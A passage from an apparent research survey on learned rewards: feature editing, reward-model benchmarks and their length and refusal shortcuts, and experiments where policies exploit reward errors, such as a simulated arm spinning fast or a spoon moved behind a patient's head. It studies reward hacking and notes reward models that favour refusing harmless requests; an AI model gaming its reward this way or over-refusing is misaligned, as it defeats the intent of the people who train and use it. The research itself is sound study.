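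The paper's system, FLEX, responds to a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by asking a language model to edit its list of features. The model can add a feature and write the code that computes it, broaden an existing feature (for example, from laptops to electronics), or remove one that no longer matters. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the weights. In small grid worlds, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best, FLEX scored 0.99 when a correction called for all three kinds of edit. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started from an exhaustive list and removed items scored 0.83, and asking the same language model once for a new list scored 0.78. Twelve participants also rated FLEX above both single-edit methods for understanding their intent, although the experimenters had decided in advance which preferences the participants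 should express.

This result supports both sides. Each robot began with the wrong features, and editing them fixed its behaviour. But GPT-4o, the language model that made the edits, already had the concept of electronics and needed only one sentence to identify it as relevant. According to the paper, the model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

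Developers of language models use written rubrics in a similar way. A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, such as giving the correct dose, mentioning the main side effect and saying when to see a doctor. A grader, usually another language model, checks each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met, so length doesn't add to the reward unless someone makes it a criterion. Older rewards with features that a designer listed by hand had the same form, but the designer can now write a feature as a sentence instead of a program.

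Rubrics have the same old weakness as feature lists, and the grader can also reintroduce shortcuts. If the grader wrongly passes an unmet criterion 5% of the time when an answer is short and 20% of the time when it is long, then padding an answer that misses four one-point criteria adds 0.6 points on average. Even though the rubric specifies the right features, the reward depends on how the grader judges them. Counterfactual pairs of answers that differ only in length would reveal this bias.

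### When two rewards fit every label

Training is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it returns can depend on details such as the network's random starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem for the whole field. For learned rewards, it means that a model with good features may still learn a reward that doesn't use them.

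Suppose a robot carries coffee across a 100 cm wide table with one side against a window. In every training video, the laptop sits 10 cm from the window and the robot passes it on the side away from the window. One reward gives a point for every 10 cm between the robot and the laptop, and another gives a point for every 10 cm between the robot and the window.

| Path's distance from the window | Laptop reward, training | Window reward, training | Laptop reward, laptop moved | Window reward, laptop moved |
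|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 40 cm | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 70 cm | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

In training, the window reward is always exactly one point higher, so both rewards give the same differences between paths. They therefore assign the same probability to every label, and no further comparisons in this room would distinguish them. If someone moves the laptop to 90 cm from the window, the two rewards rank the paths in opposite orders, and the window reward sends the coffee towards the laptop.

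In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity of this kind each type of data leaves. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only partially identifiable. The ambiguity does harm only if R₁ and R₂ lead to different results in use, such as different policies.

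Suppose an ideal judge, whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, makes unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour. The comparisons then determine the reward for everything except events that cannot happen in the training environment. If the judge compares only whole trajectories (complete runs of behaviour from a starting state), the reward can vary in two ways. One is potential shaping, which adds reward for entering certain states and subtracts it for leaving them, so that the total added over a whole trajectory is the same constant whatever the robot does. This is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. The reward can also take any value in situations the robot could never reach in training, which in the example include every scene with the laptop elsewhere.

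Judges who never make mistakes provide less information because they reveal only which of two behaviours is better. When judges sometimes make mistakes, their error rate on a pair also shows how much better one behaviour is than the other.

Skalse and colleagues find that, if the environment stays the same, most types of data determine the reward well enough to find the best policy, although error-free comparisons do not. But they write that if the learned reward is used in a new environment where the reachable situations are very different, it will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning the algorithm's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Demonstrations can fail to determine the reward well enough after much smaller changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward consistent with the demonstrations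 can have any expected value for actions whose outcomes have changed.

These theorems assume finite environments, unlimited data and people whose errors follow the formula exactly. Real preference data cover far less, so the ambiguity should be larger in practice.

### Whether pretraining breaks the tie

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that pretraining supplies the inductive bias. If two rewards fit the data equally well, a pretrained network is more likely to learn the one that relies on features it already represents strongly. Human writing contains many warnings about coffee and laptops and very few about coffee and windows.

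A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the network's activations carry the distance from the laptop with strength s₁ and the distance from the window with strength s₂, and the two rise and fall together in training. If developers train only the head, starting from zero weights and using plain gradient descent, each weight grows in proportion to the strength of its feature. The weight then multiplies that strength again, so the laptop's share of the reward is

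s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²).

If the network represents the laptop three times as strongly as the window, 90% of the reward depends on the laptop, and the robot still ranks the three paths correctly after the laptop moves. If it represents them equally strongly, all three paths score 4.5 after the move and the robot has no preference. If it represents the window three times as strongly, the robot ranks the paths in the wrong order. Pretraining breaks the tie in this model, but the direction depends on which feature the pretrained network represents more strongly. Even when the laptop is represented three times as strongly, a tenth of the reward comes from the window, and a policy could exploit that in a large enough room.

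No network can distinguish between two people's preferences from their labels alone if those labels are identical. For example, one person may want the coffee kept away from the laptop while another dislikes the draught from the window, yet both give the same labels in the training room. The same training procedure then produces the same reward for both, and that reward is wrong for at least one of them. The second person could sensibly explain that they dislike the draught, but that would solve the problem through the explanation rather than through scale.

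The experiments on RAPL provide a small test of the reply. The direct reward model had a pretrained network and 150 rankings, and it still relied on the arm and the background. But that network was a small image classifier, and a large language model might have a much better bias. If reliance on the shortcut stayed flat as models grew, with no conflict pairs in the training data, that would count against the reply. So would two other results:

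- Several copies of a reward model, trained on the same data from the same pretrained network but with different random seeds, agree on ordinary held-out pairs and disagree on conflict pairs. Pretraining would then have left the choice open.

- The copies agree with each other but follow the shortcut. Pretraining would then have supplied a bias in the wrong direction.

If large models do well after training on many conflict pairs, that would not show that scale and pretraining are enough, because the labels on those pairs would have indicated which feature to reward.

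### Where the two views part

Both views predict that a reward model trained on confounded data (data in which the feature and the shortcut always agree) can follow the shortcut when the two disagree. A poor score on conflict pairs is therefore consistent with either view. The views differ on what the network represents internally and on what would repair it.

| Test | Missing-feature view | Underdetermination view |
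|---|---|---|
| Probe the pretrained network for the feature, on examples where the shortcut varies independently | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Retrain only the head on conflict pairs | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Fit the whole training set after adding a few conflict pairs | The model treats the new labels as noise | The model fits them and relies less on the shortcut |
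| Teach the feature directly, then fit the original confounded labels | Large improvement | Little improvement, unless teaching also makes the feature stronger in the activations |
| Use a larger pretrained network with the same confounded labels | Improvement if the larger network has learned the feature | No reliable improvement |

The probe distinguishes the two views most clearly. The missing-feature view predicts that it will fail, while the underdetermination view predicts that it will succeed even though changing the feature barely changes the reward. The probe's training examples must vary the feature and the shortcut independently. Otherwise, a probe trained in the room with the fixed laptop could learn distance from the window and appear to have found distance from the laptop.

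The results may also fall between the two predictions. Bobu and colleagues' alignment measure is graded, and a network might represent correctness accurately for arithmetic and badly for medicine. The missing-feature view could then be right about some subjects and the underdetermination view about others, so experimenters should report results by subject. They should also probe the network before and after reward training. Fitting a network to a narrow set of labels can weaken features that those labels do not require, and a probe that succeeds before training and fails afterwards would mean that reward training removed the feature.

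## Why benchmark accuracy does not settle the question

As the worked example showed, a reward that follows a shortcut can score almost as well on a benchmark as one that follows the human-relevant feature, and sometimes better. Public benchmarks are collections of prompts with responses already sorted into better and worse, and researchers have run more than a hundred reward models on them. The easiest test of convergence would use these existing scores. Optimists might cite higher scores from larger and better-pretrained models as support, but because shortcuts can also score well, those results would not settle the question.

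### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most items come from existing public test sets. The ordinary chat items usually pair a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. In some of the hard chat items, the rejected response is a polished answer to a slightly different question. Other items pair a refusal with a harmful answer, or working code with buggy code. Test sets from older collections of human choices count at half weight in the overall score.

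In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used one model, GPT-4o, to write both responses to most prompts. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. They then made three versions of every response: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

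*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes a lucky guess less likely by setting one right response against three wrong ones. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer addresses the question) and ties. Prompts in the ties category have several equally right answers, which a reward model should score close together and above every wrong answer.

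| Benchmark | First released | Chance score | Highest score in the paper | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 50% | 89.0 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 50% | 70.1 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 25% on most items | 84.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |

Newer reward models may have passed these scores. All three leaders have only 8 billion parameters, and on RM-Bench the leader narrowly beat a model with 340 billion. The models also differ in their training data, so this isn't evidence against using larger models.

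### Shortcuts in the test data

The older collections in RewardBench are the simplest example of the problem. If developers train on one part of a collection and test on another, any shortcut in the training pairs is also in the test pairs. Annotators also disagree so often that, according to Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on such sets has a ceiling between 60% and 70%. In the earlier worked example, correctness and length agreed on 95% of pairs. If annotators flipped 35% of those labels, a reward that scores only correctness would be only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one that scores only length.

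Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model can get many benchmark items right by recognising the style of a strong language model. The top model on RewardBench scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat items and 76.8% on the hard ones.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for such cues without choosing them in advance. A language model proposed surface patterns and wrote each one as a small program that returns true or false for a text. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the programs on the data, kept the patterns that statistical tests linked to a label, and checked that each link held on data they had set aside.

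In the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, 163 patterns survived this search, and most of the strongest concerned length and formatting. Responses of more than 300 words were wrong 82% of the time, not far above the 75% of all responses that are wrong by design. But the reported odds ratio of 6.39 implies that responses of 300 words or fewer were right about 58% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

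Longer answers tend to win in typical training data, but shorter ones tend to win in Focus. A reward that favors length will do badly on this subset, as it should, but one that favors brevity will do well even if it ignores the question. This makes one result from Malik and colleagues hard to interpret. They trained reward models on the same data from networks of 8 and 70 billion parameters, in two families. The larger models had higher average scores (76.1 against 72.8 in one family, 72.2 against 68.2 in the other) but lower Focus scores (86.5 against 90.7, and 77.8 against 88.9). The larger models may have relied more on length or been worse at detecting off-topic answers, and they also had less tuning.

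In the Safety subset, apologetic words such as "sorry" were associated with the right response, with an odds ratio of 25.5. When the prompt concerned personal information, the response with a refusal phrase was always the right one. This happens because each Safety item pairs one refusal with three responses that comply. A reward that scored only refusal would do very well, even if it favoured refusing harmless requests. RewardBench and RM-Bench guard against this by including harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which the right response is to answer.

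Refusal wording is not clearly a shortcut, though, because people want a refusal when the request is harmful. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar case in classifiers that label text as positive or negative. Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but removing them barely changed the classifier's output in any of the 13 patterns they could test. They explain that these correlations are not shortcuts because such words express the sentiment of the text.

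In the Ties subset, 195 patterns survived, and responses much longer than the prompt again tended to be wrong. Only four patterns survived in mathematics, including the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in right answers. Three survived in factuality, and none of the 95 candidates survived in precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested no reward model on these data, so they showed that the cues exist but not that any model uses them. Even a strong cue may not affect a model. In their experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of the two networks they trained.

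### Right answers for unknown reasons

A preference label records which response won but not why. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, and 4.66 to the wrong answer with an extra clause. An accuracy test counts the correct answer's 0.01 lead over the first wrong answer as a full success, although the Bradley-Terry formula turns that lead into only a 50.2% chance of winning. The extra clause raised the reward by 0.19, much more than the 0.01 difference between the correct answer and the same answer with the error.

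A benchmark's labels can also share a source of error with the training data. For the factuality items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude judge the answers and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed. One of their two training collections, the Tulu mix, also consists of GPT-4o's judgements. Reward models trained on the Tulu mix scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than models trained on the other collection, for all five of the smaller networks they compared. The Tulu mix may teach more about facts, but it may also teach which kinds of answers GPT-4o favours, and that would also raise scores on a test GPT-4o helped to label.

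Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's scores also depend on which model wrote the response. Each reward model ranked responses from the language model it started from slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark whose correct answers come mostly from one model family would therefore favour reward models from that family, so Malik and colleagues used responses from many models.

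### What style-controlled pairs isolate

A reward model may fail a mathematics item because it judges answers by length or because it can't do the mathematics. The second explanation is often plausible. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model that started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6% on the mathematics items, while one that started from a Llama model ten times the size scored 69.9%.

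RM-Bench separates skill from style better than the other two benchmarks do. It has three versions of each response, so Liu and colleagues can compare every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. They report "easy" accuracy on pairs where the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, "normal" accuracy on pairs where both have the same style, and "hard" accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

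| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork and Nemotron models have almost the same average accuracy, but differences in style lower the Skywork model's accuracy by 42 points between easy and hard items and the Nemotron model's by 25. These drops are good evidence that the models rely on length and formatting, which neither the average nor RewardBench's single accuracy figure would show. Accuracy on normal items is a rough measure of skill, but comparing a model with the same network trained directly on the intended feature is a better one.

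Accuracy on hard items, where the wrong answer has the richer style, is misleading on its own. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues also tested as a reward model, has the highest hard accuracy of the 20 models they list, but it does worse on easy items, where the right answer has the richer style. It seems to have a smaller bias in the opposite direction, towards short, plain answers. A reward that ignored style would be about equally accurate on easy and hard items.

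Even these pairs leave several things uncontrolled. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the long ones, so they contain less information, and people may have good reason to prefer the longer version. Same-style pairs are not always the same length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed right ones 351, so a reward model that favours longer answers loses points even on normal items. The design also varies only length and formatting, so a model could reward confident wording or flattery and still show no gap between easy and hard accuracy.

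### Test items in the training data

RewardBench is public, and many of its items come from older public test sets, so a developer can train on them, knowingly or not, or keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Malik and colleagues wrote RewardBench 2 partly for this reason. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and a check against 20 common tests found no overlap.

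Malik and colleagues' evidence that developers had tuned to the older benchmark is indirect. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Leading models also scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, but much of that drop could come from its format, which requires a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

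### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

If accuracy reliably predicted how good a policy the reward would produce, it might not matter much why a reward model got the items right. An early test suggests that accuracy is not a reliable predictor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization and two variants with different loss functions. For each model, they compared the accuracy of its implicit reward on preference pairs with how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

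Accuracy had little or no correlation with summary quality for direct preference optimization and one variant. The other variant showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict quality. The experiments used small models on one task, and each implicit reward came from the policy itself, so the result may not carry over to separate reward models.

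Liu and colleagues compared four separate reward models, each trained on a different preference collection, with the policies that reinforcement learning produced from them. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong in their summary, but with so few reward models it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also chose hard accuracy for some tasks and normal accuracy for others.

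The largest of these comparisons gives different answers for two uses of a reward. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses to each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the picks. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Four of the runs show the pattern:

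| Reward model's starting network and training | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the policy's, both preference collections | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Same as the policy's, Tulu mix, high learning rate | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Same as the policy's, labels deliberately flipped | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both preference collections | 72.9 | 54.5 |

Very poor reward models produced poor policies. Between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, however, a higher score made almost no difference, and the highest-scoring reward model barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this failure to the reward model and the policy having started from mismatched networks. They advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

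Distribution shift may also be part of the explanation. Best-of-N sampling chooses among responses that the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards new ones, where a shortcut may stop agreeing with what people want. The experiment tested this poorly because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (saved version) of each policy, which left out any later decline from overoptimization. Many of the standard tasks have answers that a program can check. A policy that learned to pad its answers would lose little on such tasks, so even a strong correlation would not show that the reward ignored length.

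### What a better test needs

Each weakness above suggests a requirement for a test that could decide between the views.

1. The experimenter should know the true reward. Otherwise the test's labels may share the errors of the annotators or language models that produced the training labels.

2. All the reward models in a comparison should learn from the same preference pairs, with a known counterexample fraction. Size and pretraining should vary one at a time, with several random seeds for each setting and equal effort spent on tuning.

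3. The test should report accuracy on conflict pairs separately, and the shortcut should favour the wrong answer in both directions. For length, this means some pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and others in which it is shorter.

4. Reliance should come from score differences on counterfactual pairs, not just from wins and losses. People should check that each edit changed only the intended feature.

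5. A separate measure of skill should show whether the network could have followed the human-relevant feature. Without it, a low score could mean either the wrong feature or too little ability.

6. The experimenter should write the test items after the models' training data are fixed, and keep them private until the comparison is over.

7. The experimenter should also train a policy on each learned reward and track the true reward throughout, including after it peaks. As the earlier example of padded answers showed, a shortcut that never changes the winner of a test pair can still determine what the policy does.

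## Testing on shifted data where the true reward is known

To test whether a learned reward follows the human-relevant feature or the shortcut, an experimenter needs data that the two would rank differently, and a true reward to check the learned reward's rankings against. The true reward should also be able to score behaviour that nobody has labelled, because a policy that maximizes the learned reward will produce plenty of it.

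### Sources of a true reward

The most convenient true reward is a short program. In Reacher, a standard simulated task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and the reward at each step is

R = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the torques)².

The program can score any movement, so the experimenter can generate as many labels as needed and later score whatever the policy does. But this formula has only two terms, and the network's inputs contain both quantities. It is informative if a network fails to learn such a simple reward, but we learn little about features like honesty if it succeeds. These tests also tend to use small networks without pretraining, and the experimenter has to simulate the judges' mistakes.

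Some questions have answers that a program can check. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a set of connected points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Mathematics problems are similar. These tests use text, so they can be run on pretrained language models, and they measure correctness, which people care about. They leave out qualities that no program can check, such as tact or whether an explanation suits the reader. A program that checks only the final answer will also pass a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning.

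For everything else, a gold reward model can stand in for people, as in the scaling studies that the next section covers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) similarly used GPT-4 to choose between answers that newer models had written. A gold model can score any text, but a smaller model that learns the gold model's shortcuts will appear to have converged on the right features.

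### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues used coded rewards for Reacher and for two assistive tasks, in which a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They paired each of the resulting 324 movements with every other and used the true reward to label the 52,326 preference pairs without error. They fitted a small network to the pairs and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

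| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour with the highest learned reward. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks. In Reacher, it scored 45.0 and the good policy 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in raising the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward.

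The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training movements, fast rotation coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the network gave angular velocity a small positive weight. This did little harm on the training pairs, but a spinning arm turns far faster than anything in those pairs, and a small weight multiplied by a very large speed can outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The learned reward had correctly given a lower score to a movement in which the arm folded without spinning than to a successful reach. The padded answers in the first section scored highly in the same way, through a small bonus for length.

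The error in Feeding didn't require an irrelevant feature. The network's inputs include the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's position along each axis. The true reward depends on the size of this difference, not its sign. Most training movements approach the mouth from the front, where moving closer to the mouth also means moving toward the back of the head, and the network learned to reward the signed difference. Suppose the mouth is at 0 and positions in front of the face are negative. A spoon that moves from −10 cm to −2 cm gains 8 points under either reward. If it continues to +10 cm, behind the patient's head, it gains another 12 points under the signed reward and loses 8 under the true one.

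Tien and colleagues also removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities. The Reacher policy improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the network there was misusing an input that does affect the true reward. A list of irrelevant features would therefore miss some shortcuts, since a shortcut can also use a relevant feature in the wrong way.

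### More data, larger networks and noisier judges

Repeating the experiment with 780 and 7,140 pairs showed that the effect of more data varied by task. In Feeding, success rose from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with the full set. In Itch Scratching, it never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher, the learned reward's test accuracy rose with more pairs, from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the resulting policy's average true reward improved from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7.

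HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is the counterexample, because more data largely fixed its learned reward. With 780 pairs, the learned reward again scored its own poor policy above the one trained on the true reward (1,608 against 1,101). With 7,140 pairs the two scores were nearly equal, and with 52,326 the policy trained on the true reward scored far higher (816 against 191). The policy trained on the learned reward still succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the one trained on the true reward, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning to help.

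They attribute the difference to HalfCheetah's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. HalfCheetah therefore supports the optimists' claim that labels can select a quantity the network already has. But in Feeding, the network also received the position of the spoon relative to the mouth and learned to use it wrongly.

Larger networks gave mixed results. Only the Feeding policy improved steadily with network size, and only with the largest data set. In Reacher, performance first rose with size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 pairs, larger networks did worse, which is unsurprising because they usually need more data. These networks had a few hundred units and started from random weights, so the results are evidence against relying on network size alone but don't test larger networks with pretraining.

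The simulated judges could also make mistakes. Some chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, some gave less weight to the early part of a movement, some skipped pairs where both movements were poor, and some flipped 10% of their labels. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. The Bradley-Terry judges mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, yet adding more pairs from them seemed to make the policy worse. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

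This does not contradict the proof by Skalse and colleagues that judges' mistakes carry useful information, because that proof assumes unlimited comparisons. With a limited set of movements, the network must separate the mistakes from the signal, and it can get this wrong in places the test pairs never cover.

Two further experiments bear on the missing-feature view. In Feeding, hiding the food from the reward model cut the policy's success rate from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward had a success rate of 0.990 without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. In Itch Scratching, the reward model had enough information to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch. More data, larger networks, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not produce a good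 policy, but adding one input that stated whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically. The network was not pretrained, and a pretrained one might already represent that concept.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. First, they penalized the policy for straying from the training data, as judged by a second network. The policy did even worse because it could now exploit that network's errors too. They also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds they sampled ten movements from the current policy, labelled pairs involving them and updated the reward. The test error was very low, but the policy remained poor. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but it shows that labelling the policy's own movements does not automatically correct the reward.

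### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing a reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute and can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

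Their alternative is a distance between two rewards called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Before comparing the rewards, it removes potential shaping, which never changes the best policy, by computing

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s is a situation, a is an action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Capital letters stand for random draws, and E averages over them. If shaping adds reward for entering a situation, the formula's extra terms cancel it.

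EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions (steps from one situation to the next), called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

It is 0 for rewards that differ only in harmless ways, 0.71 for rewards with no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues measured how far two learned rewards were from the true reward. One reward came from a network with three layers of 256 units, and the other from a network with layers of 128 and 64 units. They measured this distance on the states in the reward model's training data and on the states reached while training a policy. The correlations in the table follow from the formula.

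| Where the distance is measured | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Training states | 0.210 (correlation 0.91) | 0.233 (correlation 0.89) |
| States reached in training the policy | 0.707 (correlation 0.00) | 0.598 (correlation 0.28) |

On training states, the larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward. On the policy's states, it had no correlation with the true reward, while the smaller network's reward had a weak one. Judges' mistakes caused the same reversal in Feeding. A reward learned from judges who sometimes erred was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the policy's states (0.164 against 0.130). The capacity comparison involves only two small networks, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, not that it is a general trend.

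To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over random combinations of situations and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. So some of the distance in the table may come from combinations that no policy would produce.

The choice of coverage distribution can also hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random movement and 0.00005 on data from an expert, because both rarely reach that spot. On a mixture of the two it was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with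 −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

In the same maze, a reward learned from preference comparisons did well: its distance on the random-movement data was 0.069, and its policy earned −5.6. It also worked in a second maze, not in its training data, where the wall was in a different place. These mazes are much simpler than the task of feeding a patient, but the result shows that preference learning does not always fail when conditions change.

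EPIC also shows what is at stake in using a gold reward model. Because the distance obeys the triangle inequality,

D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, gold) + D(gold, true).

If the gold model is 0.20 from the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.05 from the gold model could be as far as 0.25 from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues proposed using a stand-in when the true reward takes a lot of computation, so that an experimenter could measure the distance between the two once and reuse it. When the true reward is human judgement, nobody can measure that distance directly.

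### What a small error guarantees

The regret of a policy is the true reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for a policy that is optimal under the learned reward,

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the frequency of each transition in the coverage distribution is at least its frequency under either optimal policy. If one of these policies makes a transition a thousand times as often as the coverage data contain it, K is at least 1,000. If the data never contain that transition, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

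Low error on the training distribution can't guarantee low regret by itself. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible answers, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learned reward is correct for every answer except the worst, which it scores at 2 instead of 0. It ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly, and its EPIC distance from the true reward, with all answers weighted equally, is only about 0.03. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward will always give the worst answer and lose a full point, the most it could lose. K is 10,000 here, so the bound allows a regret in the thousands and is no help.

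The error does more harm when the policy is optimized harder. Best-of-16 sampling from answers drawn at random would pick the bad answer only 0.16% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning can keep making that answer more likely until the policy gives no other. Better training accuracy would make such errors rarer, but a single remaining error could still do harm if the policy reaches it.

### Language models on unfamiliar instructions

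The networks in the robot experiments were not pretrained, so we can learn little about pretraining from them. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested pretrained language models on 69 distribution shifts. For each shift, they trained a reward model on one set of response pairs to tell which response follows an instruction better, then tested it on a different set. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model with about 30 billion parameters.

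Most shifts were "extreme", meaning the test pairs came from a very different subject, level of difficulty, language or context. For example, a reward model trained on Python programming was tested on answers about American history. The others were "probing" shifts, built to expose a specific error. In one, the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in the test. Another offered the responder an incentive such as $100 for disobeying the instruction.

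To separate reliance on the wrong feature from lack of ability, Clymer and colleagues defined elicitation as

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the model's accuracy on the test task after training only on the original pairs, and T is its accuracy after training on up to 650 examples of the test task itself. The model trained on Python scored 84% on history, with an elicitation of 87%, so its T was about 97%. If the test task contained a shortcut of its own, they measured T on a cleaned version.

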